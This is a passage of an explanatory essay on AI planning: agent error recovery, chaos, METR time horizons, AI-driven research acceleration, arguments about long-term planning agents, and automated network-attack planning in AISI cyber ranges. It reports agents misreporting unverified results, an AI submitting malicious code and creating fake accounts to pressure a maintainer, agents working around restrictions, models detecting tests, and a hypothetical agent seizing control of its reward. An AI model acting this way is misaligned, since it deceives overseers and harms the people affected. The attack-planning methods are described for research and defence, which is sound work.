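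More reasoning between actions helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 42 per cent of the changed tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 62 per cent at its highest. Training on similar changes also helped. Qwen3-8B, a small model, solved 11 per cent of the changed tasks after ordinary training and 29 per cent when half of its training tasks contained such changes.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of older systems, most of which used several agents, to find where recovery breaks down. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

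When agents did make a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, like the dispatcher who updates the truck's position but not the map. No response removed the whole error, partly because the sample contains only failed runs and so leaves out any run with a successful repair. A language model labelled the runs, and no human checked its labels.

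Some errors also cause damage that a new plan does not undo. The researchers describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the next 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory would let it try again, but the account would keep the wrong name.

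### The limit set by chaos

In some systems, even a planner with perfect rules cannot see far ahead. A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. An initial measurement error ε becomes roughly εe^(λt) after time t, where λ is the rate of growth. If the forecast is useful until the error reaches some limit δ, it lasts for

T = (1/λ) × ln(δ/ε).

Making the measurement a thousand times more accurate divides ε by 1,000 and adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the useful forecast time. Another thousandfold improvement adds only the same amount. Some uncertainty always remains because every instrument has limited precision, as AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out.

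Jeffrey Heninger (2023) worked out an example for pinball. With discs of 2 centimetres radius spaced 5 centimetres apart, uncertainty about the ball's path grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An initial error the size of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, and it is then no longer possible to predict whether the ball will hit the next disc. Here λ is ln(5), or about 1.6 per bounce, so measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about four bounces.

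The weather is also chaotic, and forecasters cannot predict it in detail more than about two weeks ahead. But the formula does not apply to every system that is hard to predict. If a truck leaves ten minutes late on an open road, it arrives about ten minutes late, so the error does not grow. If the planner does not know that a road is closed, the delivery fails, and measuring the truck's position more accurately would not help. For a negotiation or a war, there is no agreed way to measure the error or its growth rate, so the formula gives no useful number. Some averages also remain predictable in a chaotic system. Forecasters can expect summer to be warmer than winter even though they cannot predict rain on a particular day next year.

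### Control without a long forecast

A planner that can act repeatedly may not need a long forecast. In *feedback control*, a system measures the current state, corrects any deviation from the desired one, and soon measures again. A driver keeps a truck in its lane this way without predicting every bump in the road.

Suppose a device could nudge the pinball back to within 0.1 millimetres of the desired path after every bounce. The error would grow to 0.5 millimetres by the next bounce, before the device corrected it again. The device could keep the ball on course for thousands of bounces, even though nobody could predict the ball's uncorrected path for more than a few. If the device acted only after every fourth bounce, the error would reach 6.25 centimetres, and the ball would already have missed a disc.

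A commenter on the forum thread *You can't predict a game of pinball* argued that the better someone can control outcomes, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits prediction but argues that this would not stop a far more capable system from outsmarting people.

Both arguments depend on how much the system can measure and change. Feedback works only if the measurements are accurate enough and the corrections are strong enough and made before the error grows too large. The system must also use what it measures, which the agents in the failed runs often did not do. Feedback cannot help when a single irreversible action decides the outcome, such as using the last of the fuel on a road that turns out to be closed.

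## Whether planning ability will keep growing, and what more of it would buy

Whether planning systems will get much better and whether a much better planner would gain much power are separate questions. A system could learn to carry out a year-long plan without a mistake and still achieve little if nobody can foresee the conditions of the later months. There is a measured trend to debate on the first question, but less evidence on the second.

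### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of progress is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do each task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result. The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it got the score without doing the work.

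METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The chance of success is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The number β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives t = h × 4^(−1/β), so with β = 1 the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon.

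A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

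### Tenfold growth in a year

In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours (more than three working days) on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best models of March 2025 reached about an hour.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means about tenfold growth each year. At that pace, models' time horizon would grow from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, a working year, in about 22 months. At the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, the same growth would take more than three and a half years. Early in 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the older trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She already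 thought her month-old software forecasts were much too conservative.

### How firm the numbers are

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from a few attempts and leaves out the people who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty to the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles, but the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same, and so does the doubling time. The trend would change only if the error grew with task length. That could happen if METR's strongest testers took the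 hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

Time-horizon estimates are least reliable for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that when the collection grew from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, 31 of them were at least eight hours long. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that human times in the November collection are also mostly estimates. The choice of tasks also affects the results. With the January collection, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single mistake in the curve-fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

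Tenfold growth in time horizon may also not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.6 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of an hour, so models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. That may have contributed to the speed-up in those years, but it cannot explain the growth since then.

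Time horizons at higher success rates are even harder to estimate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* set off a dispute over Claude Opus 4.5, whose 80 per cent horizon METR puts at 42 minutes. The critic's model gives about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 5 minutes for a task picked at random, because a few very hard tasks lower the average success rate. The estimate for a random task is the relevant one for someone who wants to rely on a plan.

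### Reasons to expect slower growth

Longer tasks take more computation because a reasoning model has to write more text, and in a standard transformer each new token also involves a comparison with all the earlier ones. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists cost among the limits on *inference-time compute*, the computation a model uses while answering. But the alternative is paying a skilled person. At $100 an hour, 27 hours of work costs $2,700, which buys a great deal of computation. So I expect cost to determine how often people use long plans before it determines whether models can make them.

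Training is another possible limit. Recent gains owe much to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires tasks with answers that a program can check, and long tasks of that kind are scarce and slow to run. A model that works through a simulated week may get only one result to learn from, a pass or fail at the end. The Generals.io network similarly learned nothing while its random play almost never captured a base. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, argues that computing budgets are also a limit. If a laboratory raises reinforcement learning from 1 to 50 per cent of its training computation, that training grows fiftyfold with no increase in the total. After that, it can only double before it takes up the whole budget. The post therefore predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. METR's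 figure for November 2026 still shows tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

The gap between checkable and open-ended work is the most serious of these objections because it concerns what the trend measures. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

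The same gap appears in ordinary programming. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* sets out a common explanation, which is that the value of a research idea may take years to become clear, so there is no quick signal to train on. Strategy has the same problem, because a general learns whether a campaign plan was good only by fighting the campaign.

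Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the horizon on real tasks was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. The comparison is loose because forecasters derived those estimates from scores on a different index. METR also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work, so a gap of this size does not contradict its results. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied, although four months at one company is a short record.

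### Whether AI can speed up its own improvement

Growth could also continue, or accelerate, because AI does more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its conclusions that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

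Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total. Suppose that progress on algorithms depends equally on labour and on computation for experiments:

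progress = √(labour × experiments).

With experiments held fixed, doubling progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra then raised the estimate to about ten, because researchers find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work.

The same arithmetic implies that progress could slow, because if labour keeps growing while computation does not, each further doubling of progress needs another fourfold increase in labour. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that the doubling already achieved rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but that a shortage of computation could still slow progress later. Over the next year or so, continued rapid growth on checkable tasks is therefore more likely than a slowdown. The measurements don't support a comparable forecast for plans that nobody can score until they have been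 carried out in full.

### The case that long-range strategy gains little

Barak and Edelman (2022) argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that even a far better long-range planner would have no decisive advantage over people.

Barak and Edelman distinguish work that others can assess on its own merits, such as a software engineer's or an architect's, from the strategy of a company's or country's leader, which nobody can assess with confidence until it has played out. They call a system that does the first kind of work *short-term AI*, and a system that pursues its own strategies over years *long-term AI*.

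Barak and Edelman also argue that a long-term AI would compete against people who have short-term AI of their own to write code, secure networks and simulate the effects of decisions, whereas a chess program faces an unaided human. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and the other run entirely by AI. Because both use AI engineers, the all-AI firm can win only through better strategy.

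They then argue that better strategy is worth little. They consider large systems of interacting people chaotic, so beyond some point even the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb, which a person can also apply. An AI chief executive might propose sacrificing a profitable division, as a chess program sacrifices its queen, for reasons that only a vast tree of moves and replies could explain. The firm would have to follow the strategy blindly to the end, and one unforeseen event could ruin it.

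Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Chief executives of large companies averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, yet the executives earned three times as much. Jobs that demand longer-range decisions do not seem to go to the people with the highest scores. But executives of companies with 10 to 24 employees averaged only 0.4, which suggests that ability matters more as the job grows. Differences among people are also weak evidence about a system far outside the human range.

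Barak and Edelman's argument depends mostly on the claim that chaos limits how far ahead skill can help, which is also the hardest part to test. No one has measured how fast errors grow in a war or a market, so skill could stop helping a week ahead or ten years ahead. In 2022 long-term AI seemed remote because reinforcement learning had had little success outside games, but reinforcement learning now drives much of the progress in coding and mathematics. The argument also assumes that people will have comparable tools, which is true only for those who can get them and use them in time. Barak and Edelman also expect AI to surpass people at hacking, so their argument gives little reassurance to a company whose network an attacker can enter with a short plan.

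### How much room there is to forecast better

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think most of the remaining error in both tasks is *irreducible*, meaning it comes from chance in the events themselves, and that people are already close to the limit.

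A common score for forecasts shows what this means. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

No forecaster can remove the first term. If an event has a 70 per cent chance and a person forecasts 60 per cent, the average score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would score 0.21, which is only 0.01 better.

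The weak point is that p depends on what the forecaster can find out. Someone with good private polling might justifiably put the same event at 95 per cent, which would lower the irreducible term from 0.21 to less than 0.05. A system that reads local news in fifty languages every hour could lower the limit in the same way, without understanding politics any better.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, lists the forecasting prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. Scores from late 2025 had not yet falsified it. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty, where lower is better. The institute extended the models'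 rate of improvement in a straight line and estimated that they would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, so a clear and lasting AI lead on geopolitical questions would refute them. Parity would make their prediction look fragile but would not refute it. An average score on ForecastBench is a poor substitute for results on geopolitical questions, because many of the benchmark's questions are about share prices, temperatures and other numerical series.

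### Speed, copies and many short plans

Even if AI never forecasts much better than people, a planner can gain from small advantages that it uses often. Suppose each decision is a contest with even odds, and better planning raises the chance of winning to 52 per cent. The difference is hard to notice in a single decision, but over 1,000 independent decisions, the better planner has about a nine in ten chance of winning more than half. It needs to forecast only the result of each decision. A trucking company could outgrow its rivals this way by choosing slightly better routes every day.

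A faster planner can make more decisions in the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that speed is a real human limitation but consider it irrelevant in most areas. They note that people build narrow automatic tools for tasks that need it, such as controlling a reactor. This argument holds when the fast part of the job is small and well defined, but it is weaker when an opponent keeps changing the problem. They acknowledge that requiring a person to approve every action tends to lead either to approval without real review or to a system that loses to a less careful one. They also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and different dynamics.

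In Cotra's account, a tenfold gain in research labour is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which helps more than adding ten colleagues, because colleagues have to divide the work and explain it to one another. Many copies of one model have some of that advantage, because they start with the same knowledge and conventions, as the Hanabi programs did, and an operator can assign thousands of them to separate tasks at once. But if one copy is wrong about a network or a road, the others probably are too, and an opponent who finds the weakness can use it against all of them.

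These replies show that being unable to forecast far ahead does not by itself limit AI's power, but they do not show that AI would win every contest with people who have AI of their own. Much depends on whether opportunities repeat. A small edge adds up for someone who can try again every day, but a government deciding whether to launch a war may get only one attempt.

### Agents that nobody can test safely

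Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argue in a 2024 *Science* article, *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*, meaning systems that choose plans by estimating how well each would serve a goal over a long period.

Cohen and colleagues' main example is an agent that maximises a reward which people control and can withhold. A capable enough agent would expect to get more reward by taking control of its source and preventing anyone from interfering. Testing cannot settle whether a given agent would do this. A test that gives the agent a real opportunity to escape control is dangerous, but if the opportunity isn't real, a capable agent may recognise this and behave well until a real one comes. They therefore propose strict controls on the resources needed to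 build such agents, so that regulators would not have to wait for a failed test.

One objection is that imperfect tests can still be informative. Suppose that an agent has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous agent recognises each test nine times in ten and otherwise reveals itself. A dangerous agent then passes 20 independent tests with probability 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so an agent that passes all 20 has only about a 1.3 per cent chance of being dangerous. But if a dangerous agent always recognises the tests, the chance stays at 10 per cent no matter how many the agent passes. It stays nearly as high if all the tests share one giveaway. Recent models are moving in that direction. Girit, Hariharan and Shor, in work listed in METR's *Notes*, found them increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because the environment looked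 fake.

Another objection is that a long time horizon does not make a model a long-term planning agent in Cohen's sense, because a model that can finish a 27-hour task need not have any goal beyond that task. Regulators would have to identify which agents have long-term goals, or else cover every capable agent and ban many useful products. Barak and Edelman would reject the premise that a long-term planning agent must overpower its controllers, since people with short-term AI could still prevent and deter attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather restrict an agent's access, monitor it and keep its actions reversible. These measures can work without proof that the agent has good intentions, provided it cannot get around them.

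The incidents that companies and institutes disclosed in 2026 bear more on that proviso than on long-range planning. METR investigated how agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) describes a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic reported the same month, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. These agents could link several steps, including deceptive ones, to get past an obstacle within a task, but the incidents are not evidence of an agent that keeps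 a goal of its own from one task to the next and pursues it for months. The July test also illustrates the dilemma that Cohen and colleagues describe. Its live internet access put a real project at risk. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested.

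## Planning attacks on computer networks

An intruder usually breaks into a computer network in several steps, gaining access to one machine and using it to reach the next, until they control the one they want. In a planning model of this process, the state is the access the intruder already has, and each action requires some access and yields more. Many organisations pay professionals to attack their own networks, a practice called *penetration testing*, and much of the research on automated attacks began as an attempt to make it cheaper.

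### The shortest way in

An *attack graph* shows what further access an intruder can gain from the access they already have. In the graph below, O is the outside world, P, Q and R are machines inside a company, and T is the machine the intruder wants. The numbers are the hours each step takes, and letters in the same column stand for the same machine.

```
O --2--> P --1--> Q --2--> R --3--> T
O -------5------> Q -------8------> T
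         P -------6------> R
```

A planner can find the quickest attack by working outwards from O. Counting all times from O, reaching P takes 2 hours. Reaching Q takes 5 hours directly but 3 through P. Reaching R takes 8 hours by going straight from P to R, but 5 by going through Q. Reaching T takes 11 hours by going straight from Q to T, but 8 by going through R. The quickest attack, O to P to Q to R to T, is therefore the one with the most steps. The route with the fewest steps, O to Q to T, takes 13 hours.

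This method works only if each step depends on access to a single machine. If the last step also needs a password stored somewhere else, the planner has to track everything the intruder holds, and 20 machines allow more than a million combinations of access. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2019) traces how researchers dealt with this. Cynthia Phillips and Laura Swiler introduced attack graphs in 1998, and many later versions assumed that an intruder never loses access. FF's heuristic makes the same assumption to get a quick estimate, while these attack graphs treat it as a fact about the network. The assumption is false whenever an attack crashes a machine or somebody notices the intruder and locks them out.

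### Planning without a map

Classical planners could search for attacks once researchers had written each attack step as preconditions and effects. The company Core Security has used such planning commercially since at least 2010. The planner needs a complete description of the network, which even the owner may not have and an outside intruder almost never has.

*POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, by Carlos Sarraute, Olivier Buffet and Jörg Hoffmann (2012), represents the intruder's ignorance directly. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, assigns a probability to every configuration the network might have and updates these probabilities after each action, so the planner can work out when to inspect a machine before attacking it. Suppose a machine has one of two equally likely configurations, and a different attack works on each. An attack takes four hours and an inspection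 takes one. Guessing takes six hours on average, because the first attack fails half the time. Inspecting first always takes five. If one configuration has a 90 per cent chance, trying its attack first takes 4.4 hours on average, which is faster than inspecting first.

The computation this approach requires grows very quickly with the number of machines. Ten machines with five possible configurations each allow about 9.8 million combinations, and twenty allow 95 trillion. The planner must also account for every possible series of observations, which is the difficulty behind Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's proofs. Schwartz (2018), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the method can work well against a single machine but does not scale to many.

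Researchers then tried a model that takes less computation and treats uncertainty about each machine as chance. In an example from Speicher and colleagues, an attack succeeds with probability 0.5, does nothing with probability 0.49 and crashes the machine with probability 0.01. The planner no longer has to consider each machine's possible configurations, but it may plan repeats that cannot work. If the model treats each attempt as an independent draw, a second try appears to have a new chance of success. But if the first attack failed because the machine has the wrong configuration, every later attempt will fail too, so the person who writes the model has to rule out such repeats.

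Somebody also has to supply those probabilities, and they change as software changes. Schwartz avoided this by using reinforcement learning on a simulated network. Given only a map of the connections and a list of possible actions, the program found the best attack path in networks of several shapes and sizes. It was practical only for small networks and short lists of actions. The simulator also had to contain realistic outcomes, so the network still had to be described, but in the simulator instead of the planner. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to the harder case in which the program discovers the network as it goes.

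### Adding a language model

All these planners produced attack plans without carrying them out. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* that the planners could not read the unstructured text that real systems return, or write the exact commands for a step. Language models can do both, but the ones that Wang and colleagues examined lost track of long plans and earlier findings, and repeated steps.

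In their hybrid, a classical planner records what the intruder has achieved, determines which actions are possible and picks the next one. A language model carries out that action and translates the result into facts for the planner. The model can also revise an action's effects during the attack, so nobody has to describe the whole network beforehand. On a benchmark drawn from 120 deliberately vulnerable systems, the hybrid improved the success rate by more than 20 per cent over Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5, and cut time and cost by more than half. Claude Code alone had beaten every earlier system they tested. Sonnet 4.5 is now several generations old, so the planner may add less to a current model.

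*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) offers a reason language models do well here. After a failed attack crashes a server, a rule-based program still lists the server as running until a rule removes that entry, whereas a language model can disregard it. The explanation is plausible, but agents in other kinds of work often kept acting on false information after evidence against it appeared in their own records.

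### Choosing what to fix

A network's owner can run the same search to decide what to repair. In the small graph, the owner can close any link, for instance by updating a machine or blocking a connection. The table shows how long the quickest attack then takes.

| Links closed | Quickest remaining attack | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | O, P, Q, R, T | 8 |
| Q to T | O, P, Q, R, T | 8 |
| O to P | O, Q, R, T | 10 |
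| R to T | O, P, Q, T | 11 |
| Q to T and R to T | none | – |

Closing the link from Q to T achieves nothing by itself, because the quickest attack does not use it. An owner who ranked the repairs one at a time would therefore put it last. But closing the link from R to T as well makes the target unreachable.

Speicher and colleagues automated the choice of repairs with *Stackelberg planning*, in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds as well as possible. Each repair has a cost, and its first use can cost more than later ones, as when a firm pays a supplier once for an update and then installs it everywhere. For each budget, the program looks for the repairs that leave the attacker with the lowest chance of success.

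There are too many combinations of repairs to try them all. With 500 machines and five possible repairs for each, there are about 3.1 million pairs of repairs and 2.6 billion sets of three, and each one creates a new planning task for the attacker. The program skips combinations that cannot improve on what it has found. It solved more than half of the artificial networks with up to 800 machines within 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory. When the search did not happen to find a cheap and effective set of repairs early, it often ran out of time.

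The program worked from databases of known weaknesses, so it could not recommend closing a route that nobody had discovered. It also assumed that certain weaknesses always give an intruder full control of a machine, which exaggerates some threats and can lead defenders to spend money on the wrong repairs.

### The AI Security Institute's ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether language models can plan and carry out whole attacks in *cyber ranges*, or simulated networks. The best known, The Last Ones, represents a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to carry it out. An earlier estimate was 14 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system and takes seven steps.

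| Model | Token limit per run | Average steps (of 32) | Complete attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Part of the improvement came from better models and part from more inference-time compute. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models and reports that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59 per cent. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model can obtain this gain with a larger budget and no technical skill.

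In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. The version tested in April had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. If every step of The Last Ones were equally reliable, going from 3 to 6 complete attacks in 10 over its 32 steps would mean raising the success rate per step from 96.3 to 98.4 per cent.

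AISI also measures time horizons for shorter security tasks, at 80 per cent success and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Their horizons are very uncertain because the collection has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. When AISI removes the token limit, success rates are so high that it cannot calculate a horizon.

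### Networks that defend themselves

These ranges had no opponent, which was their most important omission for planning. They had no security staff, lacked many common defensive programs, and imposed no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so a model could keep trying things until something worked. In a monitored network, an intruder risks losing existing access with each attempt. Even a small chance of discovery at each step adds up over 32 steps, just as small failure rates do. The intruder also can't see what the defenders have noticed, so the task is more like Stratego than the truck example.

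AISI's next major range, Zero Energy, added some of these defences. It represents a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

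GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with the newer model, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with the older one, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is unlikely to be below about 78 per cent.

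How the models succeeded may matter more than how often they did. Every earlier planner, from the attack graphs onwards, chose from actions that somebody had already described, but the Astra models received only a goal. They formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had never seen in its ranges. In planning terms, they added new actions to the task, so a defender who has closed every known route may still have missed one.

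*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several limits of the test. OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and ran without one standard protective feature that did not work well in the simulation. It had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to the attack, so the test does not measure how well the models avoid detection. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems earlier than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the next version will have separate tests for an intruder who starts outside the network and one who already has a foothold. AISI nevertheless regards the score as a minimum, since a larger budget or a human guide could improve it.

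Other researchers have begun to add defences too. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) includes protection on individual machines, and the models tested could alter their attacks to get past some of it. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) sets out an experiment in which an AI defender starts 30 minutes before the AI attacker, watches the alerts and can block connections or lock accounts. The researchers record how many machines the attacker takes over and how soon the defender notices. This experiment can measure stealth, which AISI's scores on The Last Ones and Zero Energy do not. However, an AI defender may miss things a human team would catch, or catch things a human team would miss.

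### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attacks on real organisations have so far been less inventive than those in the ranges. On 24 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. Attackers were using automated tools designed for authorised testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Compared with people working without them, these tools were faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run at scale.

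The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers used, and judged that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Established good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. The agency's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), likewise forecasts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without fundamentally changing their goals.

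A week after the November assessment, the same agency responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two positions are compatible because the assessment describes what attackers had been doing with the tools they had, while the later paper responds to what the best models could do with their safeguards off. Most intruders do not need original research as long as many networks still have old weaknesses.

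Price helps explain the pattern. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the cost of a 100-million-token range run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also an open model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was much weaker than the best models, but a hundred failed runs with it cost $119. An employer could not use an agent that fails so often, but an attacker who can move on to another network loses very little with each failure, which gives many short plans an advantage over one long one.

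Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), from early November, reports that software makers were fixing hundreds of weaknesses in single updates, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, which is some evidence that the danger had not fully arrived. Defenders may have been finding these flaws first, or attackers may not have needed them yet.

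### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

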